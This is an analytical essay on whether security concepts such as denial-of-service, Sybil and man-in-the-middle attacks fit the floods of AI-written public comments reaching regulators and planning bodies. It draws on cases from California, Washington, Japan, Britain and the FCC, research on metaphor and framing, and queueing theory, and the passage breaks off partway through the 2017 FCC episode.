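# How Security Concepts Shape Threat Models of AI in Human Institutions

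## Threat models and the institutions that hear from the public

A threat model is a structured account of what somebody wants to protect, from whom or what, what that opponent can do, and how much protection is justified. Engineers developed the practice for computer systems. Since chatbots that write fluent text became common, people who run or study courts, regulators, academic journals, planning offices and open-source software projects have started to use the same vocabulary, describing the AI-written material these institutions receive as attacks on a system that needs defending. An important difference is that these institutions, unlike computer systems, exist partly to hear from the public.

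A dispute over water heaters in Southern California illustrates how the vocabulary is used. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people, voted on rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board usually receives a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. It rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. The Los Angeles Times later traced the emails to CiviClick, which sells an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. The story is available from Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

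The agency assigned its cybersecurity team to investigate. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that staff contacted 172 people whose names appeared on the emails, and five replied. Two had sent a letter and three knew nothing about it. Staff also found several messages that came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people, and one that thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule the agency had drafted. In California Environmental Voters' press release *Advocates call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to investigate AI*, Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, called the affair a "brazen attack on our democracy." A magazine for town planners ran the headline *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*.

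The evidence is weaker than the word "attack" suggests, and the word people choose for a problem can influence the remedy they choose. CiviClick's chief executive denies that the firm used AI in this campaign, though it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Three of the five people who replied said they knew nothing of their letters. Even if those five were a random sample of all the senders, the 95% confidence interval for the share who knew nothing of their letters would run from about 15% to about 95%. They were not a random sample, since 167 people never answered. The agency declined to draw a conclusion. Agency insiders thought the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, but the emails may not have decided it. A federal prosecutor had also warned the board of a legal challenge, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about cost.

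*Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports on a smaller case that followed in the San Francisco Bay Area. A software company that uses AI sent regulators at least 85 letters about another heater rule, and a business-backed advocacy group paid for them.

### How a threat model works

The analyst first lists the assets, or things worth protecting. For the air district, these might include the time of the staff who read comments and the board's understanding of what residents want. The analyst then assumes an adversary and describes its goals and capabilities. The adversary need not exist. A bank can build its vault to withstand a thief with a drill and eight undisturbed hours without accusing anyone.

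An attacker's capabilities determine which defences are worth having. An institution faces different problems from someone who can write one angry letter an evening, someone who can send 20,000 emails under names from a marketing database, and someone who can log in as a member of staff.

Entry points are the places where an outsider can submit something to the system: an email address, a web form, the microphone at a public meeting. A trust boundary is the line where material from people the system doesn't control reaches a part of the system that relies on it. At the air district, that line lies somewhere between the inbox and the moment when a board member accepts that 20,000 people oppose the rule. From then on, emails that arrived as unverified text function as a fact about public opinion.

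The last element is accepted risk, which is harm that the defender knows is possible but does not try to prevent because doing so would not be worth the money or effort. An agency that takes comments without checking who sent them risks impersonation, and someone has to decide whether to accept that risk when writing a threat model. Accepting it was probably sensible when most agenda items drew fewer than ten comments.

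The result of the exercise depends on the assumed adversary. If the analyst assumes a firm that writes in residents' names without asking them, the agency needs a way to confirm that the named people agreed, which its cybersecurity team attempted to do. But suppose 20,000 residents saw an advertisement, disliked the thought of paying more for a water heater and pressed a button to send an email. An identity check would confirm them all, and there would be no adversary to find. The emails could look much the same in both cases.

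Security engineers use two standard lists to check that they have not missed a kind of harm. The older list has three goals: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means only people with permission can read the information, integrity means only people with permission can alter it, and availability means people entitled to use the system can do so when they need it. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made much the same division in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which lists three kinds of violation: unauthorised release, modification and denial of use.

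The second list, STRIDE, came from Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg at Microsoft in 1999. Its name is an acronym for six threats, and an engineer checks each part of a design against them one by one.

| Threat | What it means | What it might look like in a comment inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A firm sends a letter under a resident's name without her knowledge |
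| Tampering | Altering data without permission | Someone edits a comment after the agency has filed it |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | A resident sends a letter, then disowns it |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people with no right to it | Commenters' home addresses leak |
| Denial of service | Stopping entitled people from using the system | Junk fills the inbox and residents' letters bounce |
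| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | An outsider gets a staff login and deletes comments |

The checklist is useful in the California case. The three people who disowned their letters may have been spoofed. They may also have pressed a button months earlier and forgotten, which would look the same to the agency as repudiation. The agency had no record that could show which had happened.

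But neither list includes a letter that is wrong even though it comes unaltered from its stated sender. "Integrity" in security means that nobody has tampered with the message, whether or not the message is true or its argument is good.

### Hearing, weighing and counting

A deliberative institution is a body, such as a court, regulator or journal, that takes in statements from people and must weigh them before it decides. A submission is anything someone sends it to consider, such as a comment, claim, complaint, paper or piece of code. A web server also takes in requests from strangers, but when it gets too many, its operator can set it to drop some at random. At worst, this may annoy a few customers.

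A public body often has no such option. British public bodies, for example, have legal duties to consider, verify and meaningfully respond to complaints and requests, as Local Government Lawyer notes. In May 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees Britain's freedom-of-information law, published guidance for authorities struggling with AI-generated requests. ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) describes requests growing in number and complexity, some of which misquoted the legislation. The guidance did not change the law, and authorities are to apply the existing principles "regardless of how a request is created" (quoted in Markson, *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests*). A citizen who has a chatbot write her request is therefore entitled to as much of an official's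 time as one who writes it herself.

The institution also weighs reasons. One letter pointing out that a traffic survey left out the school run can change a planning decision, but a thousand letters that only say "no" should not. This is why England's Planning Advisory Service, in its *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations*, tells developers to keep their tools from inventing case law or local policies and from suggesting points irrelevant to the application.

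Institutions sometimes count how many people support or oppose a proposal. In Washington State, members of the public can register "pro" or "con" on a bill through an online form, and the legislature tallies the result. The form asks for a name and address, but apparently nobody checks them, The Spokesman-Review found. More than 100,000 people signed in against a proposed income tax on millionaires in early 2026, according to the state's House Republicans. Such sign-ins mostly measure how well interest groups can organise, according to KUOW's *Supporters claim fraudulent sign-ins made Washington's proposed millionaire's tax look unpopular*, yet some lawmakers cite them. In the Washington House Democrats' statement *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire’s Tax* (2026), House Finance Chair April Berg then announced that an initial investigation had found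 potentially tens of thousands of fraudulent or duplicate entries. She also defended online comment as a way to hear from people who can't attend in person.

### What there is to protect

A threat model for a body like this has at least three assets, and it is easy to run them together.

One is staff attention, and even ordinary consultations use a lot of it. The shared planning service for Cambridge and its surrounding district receives about 9,500 comments from some 3,000 people and organisations each time it consults on a local plan, according to the Local Government Association's *Greater Cambridge Shared Planning*. MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026), a post from the British government's housing ministry, explains that planning teams spend weeks reading, sorting and summarising responses to consultations of this kind before analysis begins.

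Institutions that hear from the public also need an accurate picture of who holds which view. Japan's government received 41,421 comments on its energy plan, many with identical wording. Masaki's law-review article on mass comments, *アメリカの規則制定手続における大量コメント問題* (2025), recounts press reports that people had shared AI-written texts on social media and that some competed to post the most comments or to get a round receipt number. The ministry found that 46 people had sent 3,940 of the comments, probably with AI help, according to a note on a newspaper report, *Massive public comment submission with generated AI* (2025). Those 46 people may have broken no rule. An official who reads each comment for its content loses only time to them, but one who treats the total as a number of citizens overcounts by nearly 3,900 people.

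The quality of the reasons the institution hears also matters. A long submission full of invented precedents can mislead an official who trusts it and bury the one sound point it contains.

Harm to one of these assets doesn't always affect the others. A campaign that sends 20,000 copies of one short letter under borrowed names distorts the picture of public opinion but takes up fairly little staff time, since identical letters are easy to sort. A single resident who sends a chatbot's 160-page critique under her own name takes up a lot of staff time but doesn't distort the picture of opinion. Staff attention corresponds fairly well to availability, and the picture of opinion is related to spoofing. Because servers don't evaluate arguments, the quality of reasons has no real counterpart on either of the engineers' lists.

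### The price of writing and the price of reading

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* that institutions have long relied on the difficulty of writing to limit how much text they receive, and that once language models removed that difficulty, the people reading it could not keep up. A formal planning objection used to take hours of work or a consultant's fee. A British service called Objector now produces one within minutes for £45, according to The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning*, and a general-purpose chatbot will do it for next to nothing. Reading has not become easier at anything like the same rate. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes one resident in the English Midlands who sent more than 500 objection emails about a single housing scheme, all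 apparently AI-generated, including a 160-page "report" on a 35-page transport statement. Effort had also served as a rough signal of how much people cared. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, worries about losing that signal, and asked in Planning Magazine how a politician is to know what matters to the public if AI can bring the effort to zero.

AI can help institutions read public responses as well as help people write them. In an initial British trial, a tool cut the time needed to analyse a set of planning responses from around 18.5 hours to about 16 minutes, according to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026). If that roughly seventyfold speedup holds up elsewhere, the gap between writing responses and reading them will narrow a lot for sorting and summarising. It will probably narrow less for judging whether an objection is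 right, and the speed figure doesn't measure what the summaries left out.

Making writing easier also helps many of the people who do it. Objector's co-founder says her service "levels the playing field" for residents who cannot afford planning consultants. Schneier and Sanders likewise point out that the rich have always been able to hire writers, and they object only to astroturfing, in which an organised campaign poses as spontaneous support from many separate people. Most use may well be honest. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 suspected AI-driven surges in demand and found mostly ordinary users acting in good faith.

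### Three borrowed terms

People who describe this in the language of security rely especially on three terms. One is "adversary", which, as defined earlier, means an assumed opponent with particular goals and capabilities.

Another security term is "denial-of-service (DoS) attack", a deliberate attempt to stop legitimate users from using a service, typically by sending it more traffic than it can handle. When the traffic comes from many sources at once, the attack is called "distributed" (DDoS). *Flooded Zones Part 2* (2026), from DSHR's Blog, applies this label to AI's effect on scholarly publishing, software security and political debate.

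The third is the "Sybil attack", in which one actor presents many identities to a system that treats each as a separate actor. An online poll that allows one vote per email address is vulnerable to it, since anyone can make a hundred addresses.

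## What a borrowed security term brings with it

An official who calls a full inbox a denial-of-service attack is drawing an analogy. Dedre Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983) set out an influential account in cognitive science of how analogies work. An analogy applies knowledge of a familiar domain, the base, to a less familiar one, the target. That knowledge includes attributes, which are properties of a single thing, such as the sun being yellow, and relations between things, such as a planet revolving around the sun. An analogy carries over the relations but few of the attributes. Someone who hears that an atom is like the solar system concludes that the electron revolves around the nucleus, not that the nucleus is yellow.

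Some relations don't carry over either. The sun is both hotter and more massive than a planet, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom. According to Gentner, this is because mass belongs to a connected system. It helps determine which body orbits which, whereas temperature plays no part in the orbit. People prefer to carry over relations that are connected to each other, especially through links such as "causes", which she calls the systematicity principle.

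This is how a borrowed term can bring in claims that nobody has made. The relations in a denial-of-service attack are roughly these:

- An attacker sends requests to a server.
- The requests use up the server's capacity, which causes the server to shut out its users.
- The attacker sends the requests because he wants those users shut out.

An official may have seen only that an office is getting more messages than its staff can handle. But in the security case the term comes from, that overload is connected to an attacker and a motive, so people who borrow the term tend to infer both. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, calls these candidate inferences and stresses that they may be wrong. They have to be consistent with the rest of the mapping and with what is already known about the situation being described. If the reasoner has a goal, they should also be relevant to it. It is reasonable to guess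 that somebody filled an inbox to shut people out, but that guess needs its own evidence.

People also tend to think of analogies that look like the case in front of them. In one experiment that Gentner describes, participants had to use an analogy to argue for a position in scenarios chosen to match the plots of well-known films. 70% of participants used the film when the scenario also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when it didn't. AI-written comments arrive by computer, in bulk and at speed, so computer attacks are an easy comparison. A lobby group that pays canvassers to collect signatures may be a closer match in its underlying relations. According to Gentner, experts are better at finding these deeper matches, possibly because learning a field's technical terms helps them.

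### What each term expects to find

A security term is like a form with blanks. Anyone who applies the term to a court or a regulator has to fill in the blanks or leave them to the reader.

| Blank | DDoS attack | Sybil attack | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Someone who directs traffic from many machines in order to make a service fail | One actor who poses as many | Whoever the analyst assumes, with stated goals and capabilities |
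| Victim | The service and the people entitled to use it | A system that treats each identity as a separate actor, and its honest members | Whoever depends on the asset |
| Normal behaviour | Requests from people who want the service, within its capacity | One identity for each participant | Use of the system as its designer intended |
| Harm | Entitled users can't get through | One actor gains the influence of many | Loss of, or damage to, a listed asset |
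| Remedy | Filter or drop hostile traffic, or add capacity | Make identities costly, or tie each one to a person | Build the system to withstand the assumed capabilities |

The Southern California water-heater case fits the DDoS column poorly. The air district's board still met, heard from the public and voted, and there is no report that the emails stopped residents from getting through. The Sybil column fits better if somebody did write under other people's names. The choice of column matters because adding server capacity would not stop someone from using other people's names.

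"Normal behaviour" is probably the hardest part of a borrowed security term to define. A website operator can compare today's traffic with last month's and treat a sudden jump as suspicious, but a sudden jump in comments to a public body may just mean that people care. Kelly Hickler, a planner who works on community engagement, told Planning Magazine that a project can easily draw hundreds or thousands of legitimate online comments if it matters to people.

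The remedy also changes if the threat model names "AI" as the attacker instead of a firm that borrows residents' names. The obvious remedy is then to keep AI out. A bill that California senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced in February 2026 takes this approach. According to Planning Magazine, it would let public agencies ignore AI-generated feedback. It would also specify that AI systems are not "members of the public", which hardly anyone would dispute. A resident who holds a view and has a chatbot put it into words is a harder case, because she is a member of the public but her letter is AI-generated.

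### Terms that came from human affairs

Several of these terms described people before they described computers. "Sybil" comes from Flora Rheta Schreiber's 1973 book *Sybil*, about a psychiatric patient whose doctor diagnosed multiple personalities. In 2002, at a colleague's suggestion, the Microsoft researcher John Douceur used the name for the computing problem. Computer scientists kept the idea of one person who presents as many, dropped the illness, and added an attacker who creates the identities to gain an advantage.

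"Flash crowd", by contrast, lost its malicious element when network engineers borrowed it. In Larry Niven's story of that name, also from 1973, cheap teleportation booths let thousands of people reach a disturbance within minutes of seeing it reported on television, and some of them come to loot. Engineers use the term for a sudden overload of legitimate users.

"Sybil" came to imply malice when computing adopted it, while "flash crowd" lost some of its association with wrongdoing. People who now apply the terms to regulators and journals are bringing these altered meanings back to human affairs. A resident who comments twice, once for herself and once as secretary of a tenants' association, presents two identities in an ordinary sense, but calling this a "Sybil attack" would imply that she was cheating.

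"Adversary" has an older legal meaning, the opposing party in a lawsuit. A court has to hear that party, but a security engineer has no obligation to hear an adversary.

### A mapping that fails

The US Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments in 2017 on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. Bergstrom and West say in *Democracy*, a lesson from their online course on AI, that the vast majority were fake. They call it a "man-in-the-middle attack on democracy" when fake feedback dilutes what a community really thinks.

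In security, a man-in-the-middle attacker intercepts messages between two parties. Suppose a customer wants to send her bank an instruction. The attacker gets onto the connection between them and poses to each as the other. Encryption alone doesn't help, because the customer and the bank have each unknowingly agreed on a secret key with the attacker. He can decrypt the instruction, change the account number, encrypt it again and pass it on, while both sides see messages arriving as usual.

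| | Man-in-the-middle attack | Mass fake comments |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker is | On the line between two parties | Outside, writing to the agency as anyone can |
| What happens to a genuine message | The attacker can read, change or withhold it | It arrives unaltered, among many fakes |
| Who is deceived | Both parties, about whom they are talking to | The agency, about who wrote and how many |
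| What helps | Proof of who is at the other end of the line | Evidence that each comment comes from a real, distinct person |

Almost none of the term's original meaning carries over except that communication goes wrong and somebody is to blame. The mismatch is clearest in the remedy, since an agency could secure every connection to its website against interception and still receive millions of fake comments through those connections.

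The word "authentication" may make the mapping look better than it is. Bergstrom and West reasonably say that readers now need authentication to know that authors are real, and they worry about its effect on anonymous speech. Authentication is also the standard defence against a man in the middle, but there it usually means proving that a website holds the right key, which a server can do without any human involvement. Proving that a commenter is a real person is a different and harder task.

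Public comment does have middlemen. An advocacy platform could show a resident one letter and send the agency another. An AI tool that summarises consultation responses for officials can lose or distort an objection without anyone intending harm. An analyst looking for interception should examine these intermediaries. Bergstrom and West use the phrase only once, and nothing else in the lesson depends on it. The harm they describe, that officials can't tell what the community thinks, is real, but "Sybil attack" would have fit it better.

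### Experiments on metaphor and policy

Gentner's theory explains which inferences an analogy makes available. Whether a metaphor also changes what people want done is a separate question. Psychologists have argued about it for years, mostly using experiments that describe a fictional city called Addison.

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in a city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions contained the same crime statistics. When the students proposed solutions, 74% of the beast group favoured enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, compared with 56% of the virus group. The rest favoured social reform. Only 15 students named the metaphor as an influence, while most pointed to the statistics.

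Changing a single word had a similar effect in an online version with 253 people, where the figures were 71% and 54%. The effect disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence of the report, and when people supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor shapes how readers interpret what follows. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013) reported that the effect persisted when people chose from a list of policies, even among those who couldn't remember the metaphor.

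Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, disputed this. They ran four experiments, one in Dutch and three in English, with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 people. They added a control version that called crime a "problem", and in the first two experiments they asked participants for their policy preferences both before and after reading. The metaphor made no detectable difference in any experiment. In the largest, average support for enforcement on a scale from 0 to 2 was 1.05 among people who read "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". Reading about crime pushed people towards enforcement whichever word they saw.

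The dispute then centred on how to classify neighbourhood watch schemes, which the earlier studies had counted as enforcement. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, found that Americans had come to see them as closer to social reform. After recoding that answer, they found a gap of about 5 percentage points in the predicted direction, both in the relevant part of Steen and colleagues' largest experiment and in a new one of their own with 526 people. This reply is only partly convincing, because the direction of the effect depends on how neighbourhood watch is classified. Under the old coding, the pooled data showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Their other new experiment is better evidence, since it offered 521 people a simple choice between police patrols and education. Patrols were chosen by 61% of the beast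 group and 53% of the virus group (p = 0.039).

*A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) was largely inconclusive. It reported a successful replication with 115 participants, but the result was significant only on a one-tailed test that excluded the quarter of answers mixing enforcement and reform equally. When Christmann and Göhring included those answers, as the original study had, the result was not significant.

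*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) gives the best overall estimate of metaphor's effect, combining 91 studies with 34,783 participants. Compared with non-metaphorical wording, metaphors had an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations; researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. Metaphorical words alone had an effect of 0.04, and frames built on a metaphorical idea, such as covering an election as a contest, had an effect of 0.22. On a question that would otherwise split people evenly, 0.04 would move about 2 people in 100 and 0.22 about 9. These figures may be somewhat high, because studies in journals showed larger effects than work outside journals. The 0.22 may also partly measure the effect of different facts, because a news story that treats an election as a contest usually contains different facts from one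 about policy.

None of this research tested expert threat modellers. The participants were mostly students and members of online panels, who read a paragraph about a city they had no responsibility for. A stray word barely sways these casual readers, and it should sway an engineer who uses "DDoS" at work even less, because she knows what the term means and has time to check whether it fits. But an analyst building a threat model works through the analogy deliberately, filling in the attacker and the harm and then listing defences. If the analogy is wrong, the error enters through this explicit reasoning, which the experiments did not measure. The people most like the participants are board members, journalists and residents who read the word "attack" in a headline, and on this evidence the word alone probably changes few of their minds.

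### Emergency measures and tested methods

Scholars of international relations worry instead about what security language permits institutions to do. The Copenhagen School, a group associated with Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, holds that calling something a security problem is a political act. Someone presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something valuable, such as a nation, and if the relevant audience accepts this, measures that would normally be out of the question become acceptable. The school calls this process securitization.

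Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum applied the theory to computer networks in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009). Their main case was Estonia in 2007, where denial-of-service attacks hit government, bank and newspaper websites after the government moved a Soviet war memorial. Some people called the attacks a cyberwar. Hansen and Nissenbaum identified three habits in how people talk about such threats. Speakers describe chains of disaster in which one failure brings down everything else. They connect the large threat to ordinary experiences, such as a virus on a home computer, which makes it believable and enlists the public in defending against it. They also treat the matter as one for technical experts, which makes political choices look neutral. *Analogical Reasoning and Cyber Security* (2013), by David Betz and Tim Stevens, makes a related argument that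 the field's favourite analogies rest on unstated premises and push policy towards contests that one side must win, sacrificing the benefits of being connected.

The point about experts applies most directly to public comment. Suppose a lobby group drafts a letter and a resident approves it with one click. Whether that letter counts is a political question. A cybersecurity team can find out whether the resident clicked, but it has no special authority on how much weight her approval should carry.

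The rest of the theory fits less well so far. Bergstrom and West call the loss of any anchor to truth an "existential risk to democracy", and such alarming language is common, but official responses have mostly been ordinary. Britain's information regulator told authorities to keep applying existing rules to AI-written requests. The Southern California air district is considering human verification for all submissions, according to Planning Magazine. That could discourage some residents, but it falls far short of emergency powers. Securitization requires an audience that accepts the claim, and many of these institutions haven't accepted it.

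There is also a good case for using security terms. Henry Farrell and Bruce Schneier made it in *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy* (2018), which proposes treating a whole political system as an information system with its own threat models and points of attack. Security engineers are used to asking how someone could abuse a system before anyone has. They publish attacks so that others can test the defences, and they have often learned which defences fail. Douceur's work on Sybil attacks, for instance, gives strong reasons to doubt that a system can keep out duplicate identities without a trusted authority to verify who is who. An agency that recognises its problem as a Sybil problem can therefore rule out some schemes that would fail.

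Security also has terms for innocent explanations, such as "flash crowd", a sudden surge of legitimate visitors, and "false positive", a legitimate user whom a defence wrongly flags. People who borrow only the word "attack" do without these terms.

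## Denial of service, and crowds that overload a system without attacking it

A server has limited bandwidth, memory and processing time, and every request uses some of each. In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker sends more work than the server can do until one of these runs out, without having to break in or steal anything.

One old method, the SYN flood, exploits the exchange that opens an internet connection. Normally, a visitor's computer asks to connect, and the server replies, sets aside some memory for the conversation and waits for a confirmation. The attacker sends thousands of these requests and never confirms them. The memory for half-open connections fills up, and the next real visitor can't connect. Another method is to send complete, ordinary-looking page requests that take almost no computing work to send but much more to answer, such as searches of a large database.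 A distributed attack often uses a botnet, a network of infected computers that the attacker controls remotely, so blocking one address achieves very little.

Official definitions of denial of service include a motive. Jung, Krishnamurthy and Rabinovich's *Flash Crowds and Denial of Service Attacks* (2002) quotes the CERT Coordination Center, an American computer-security organisation, which required "an explicit attempt by attackers". *Information Security* (2020), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes a distributed attack as a "malicious attempt to disrupt normal network traffic". Traffic volume can show that people couldn't get through, but not that somebody wanted to keep them out.

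A flash crowd of legitimate users can overload a server as badly as an attack without meaning to, and an attacker can make malicious traffic look like such a crowd. Bhatia, Mohay and colleagues (2011) compared a real attack with a real crowd and wrote that "only intent separates them and not the content". They also point out that the two events need entirely different responses. The server needs more capacity to handle a crowd and a filter to stop an attack, so an operator who mistakes a crowd for an attack will block legitimate users.

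### Telling a crowd from an attack

Jung and colleagues wanted servers to distinguish flash crowds from hostile traffic automatically, so they compared logs of the two.

The study examined two crowds. The first was the audience of a popular television show, who could play along on the show's website. Over 24 hours in February 2000, the site received about 13 million requests, 9.2 million of them in the 100 minutes around the broadcast. The second crowd visited a Chilean website that posted the results of the December 1999 presidential election as they came in. That site received about 2.4 million requests in under five hours.

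Of the seven logs of hostile traffic, two from the summer of 2001 recorded attempts to guess passwords, which Jung and colleagues admit are not strictly denial-of-service attacks. The other five recorded Code Red, a worm that spread that July by exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. The hostile requests in those five logs came from computers the worm had already infected.

Total traffic rose in both kinds of event, so it could not tell them apart. The most useful sign was whether visitors came from parts of the internet that had sent the site requests before. Individual addresses were mostly new to the site in every event, so the researchers grouped them into "clusters" that sit close together on the internet, such as those on one organisation's network. During the television crowd, 42.7% of the active clusters had sent the site a request before the surge, compared with 82.9%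 for the Chilean election. In the four Code Red logs that allowed a comparison, it was 0%, 0.6%, 1.8% and 14.3%. Jung and colleagues' explanation is that real interest in a site tends to come from networks where somebody was already interested, whereas an attacker uses whatever machines he has hijacked.

The crowds also behaved differently from the hostile machines. Traffic from the crowds rose because more people came, and each person sent requests more slowly than usual because the overloaded server kept them waiting. The hostile machines did not slow down when the server did. Code Red sources sent three or six requests a minute throughout, and a typical password guesser sent between 600 and 1,000 a minute from a single address. The busiest 10% of clusters in the crowds sent 60% of the requests to the television site and 90% of those to the election site, while Code Red's requests were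 spread far more evenly. The crowds asked for thousands of different files, a few of which were very popular, but nearly all the hostile requests in any one log were for one to three files.

Each of these signs has a rough counterpart in a public body's inbox.

| Sign | Flash crowd | Hostile traffic | Counterpart in an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the growth | More visitors | More machines, or a few very busy ones | Are more people writing, or are a few people writing far more? |
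| Familiarity | Many clusters seen before | Few or none seen before | Do the senders come from places and groups the body already hears from? |
| Response to delay | Each visitor slows down | Each machine keeps its pace | Do people wait or give up when replies are late, or do submissions keep arriving on a schedule? |
| Spread | Concentrated in some networks | Fairly even | Do the letters come mostly from the area or trade the decision affects? |
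| Content | Many files, a few very popular | One to three files | Do the submissions raise a range of points, or do they all repeat one text? |

These counterparts are much weaker evidence than the originals. A thousand parents who sign the same letter about a school crossing would look hostile if judged by content, although petitioners have always signed shared letters. The 46 people who sent nearly 4,000 comments on Japan's energy plan would look hostile if judged by the first sign.

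Familiarity is the best sign a server has that a request is genuine, but it is probably the worst one for a public body to use. Jung and colleagues propose that an overloaded server should drop requests from clusters it has never seen. They concede that this is biased against small clusters, which are less likely to have visited before, but accept the bias because the server can't answer everyone and the rule lets it answer more real visitors overall. For a regulator, the equivalent of a small cluster is a person with no organisation behind her who has never written to it before. A regulator that favours familiar senders in a consultation will hear mainly from trade associations and regular campaigners.

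The evidence on the attack side was also thin. The four logs behind the 0% to 14.3% range contain only 414 hostile requests in total, far too few to overload a server, and the smallest log contains 28. The figures show how a worm's victims were distributed across the internet in July 2001, and a botnet assembled to attack one site might be distributed differently.

Bhatia and colleagues' later comparison shows that the pattern of new addresses depends on the kind of attack. They compared an hour of traffic from a real distributed attack in August 2007 with 92 days of requests to the 1998 football World Cup websites. In their account, an attacker triggers all his machines at once, so the target sees a burst of new addresses at the start and few afterwards, while a crowd keeps producing new addresses as the news spreads. In Jung and colleagues' largest Code Red log, however, the hostile traffic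 kept drawing in new sources because the worm was still spreading. A steady supply of new sources therefore suggests a crowd in one study and an attack in the other. Bhatia and colleagues counted addresses while Jung and colleagues counted clusters, but this explains only part of the conflict.

Attackers can also study these signs and mimic a flash crowd by slowing their machines down, varying the pages they request and staggering their start times. In 2005 Srikanth Kandula and colleagues designed a defence against such attacks. Their system asked visitors to solve a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that was easy for people and hard for software, instead of trying to classify the traffic. Bhatia and colleagues note that such puzzles delay legitimate visitors and worked only until attackers had software that could solve them. Classifying traffic has also been difficult. One method they review, which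 looked for unusual similarity between streams of traffic, was right about 65% of the time on real data. Another could detect an attack but couldn't identify which visitors were hostile.

### How a small increase can cause a large delay

A service that runs close to its limit can fail without an attacker and even without much of a crowd. The simplest model in queueing theory shows why. Suppose an office can clear μ cases a day on average and receives λ cases a day. Cases arrive at random, they vary in how long they take, and the office handles them one at a time in order of arrival. (Formally, arrivals follow a Poisson process and handling times an exponential distribution.)

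Write ρ for λ/μ, the share of the time that the office is busy. In the long run, the probability that there are exactly n cases in the office is (1 − ρ)ρⁿ, which makes the average number of cases λ/(μ − λ). A general result called Little's law says that this average equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time W that a case spends in the office. Dividing by λ gives

W = 1/(μ − λ).

So the delay depends on the gap between capacity and demand. For an office that can clear 100 cases a day:

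| Cases arriving per day | Average time in the office | Average number of cases in the office |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 days | 1 |
| 80 | 0.05 days | 4 |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 19 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |
| 99.9 | 10 days | 999 |
| 100 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

An increase from 95 to 99 cases a day, about 4%, makes the average delay five times as long. This happens because staff can't use spare hours on a quiet Monday to clear Thursday's rush in advance, and with only one case a day of slack, they take a long time to recover from each busy week. At 105 arrivals a day they never catch up, and the backlog grows by five cases a day, or about 1,250 over a working year.

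Harder cases can delay an office as much as extra cases do. Suppose 95 cases a day still arrive but each takes 5% longer to handle, perhaps because submissions have become longer, as AI-written ones often are. Capacity falls from 100 to about 95.2 cases a day, and the average time a case spends in the office rises from 0.2 days to about 4.2. A manager who only counted incoming cases would see no change and might well look for someone to blame for the delay.

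The model is crude because it ignores overtime, the sorting of urgent cases from routine ones, and the loss of some applicants who give up. Its averages also describe a settled state, which the queue can take a long time to reach. For the office with 99 cases a day, the queue takes on the order of 400 days to adjust, so the delay would rise slowly for a year or more after a single small increase in cases. But the basic relationship holds for a wide range of queues, and it doesn't depend on motive, because λ includes every case regardless of who filed it or why.

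### The attack that the FCC reported

In May 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) told the public that attackers had hit its online comment system. Fifteen months later, its inspector general concluded that the supposed attackers were mostly television viewers.

The FCC had published its plan to repeal the net neutrality rules on 27 April. At around 11 p.m. on Sunday 7 May, the comedian John Oliver used a segment of his HBO programme *Last Week Tonight* to urge viewers to file comments against the plan. Traffic to the comment system jumped at about 11:30, and by early morning people could not get through. A contractor measured a 3,116% increase in traffic. According to the inspector general's figures, quoted by InsideSources, the site normally sent out about 172 gigabytes of data a day, but it sent about 4,500 between 7 and 8 May. That is 26 times the daily average, whereas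 a 3,116% increase would be 32 times, so the two figures probably cover slightly different periods.

David Bray, the FCC's chief information officer, wrote in an email that day that he was "99.9% confident" outsiders were deliberately tying up the server. He suspected "trolls" from the message board 4chan, and argued that normal people can't repeatedly file a comment by hand in less than a millisecond. That afternoon the FCC issued a press release in which he reported multiple distributed denial-of-service attacks and called them "deliberate attempts by external actors" to bombard the system. He said the people responsible "were not attempting to file comments themselves".

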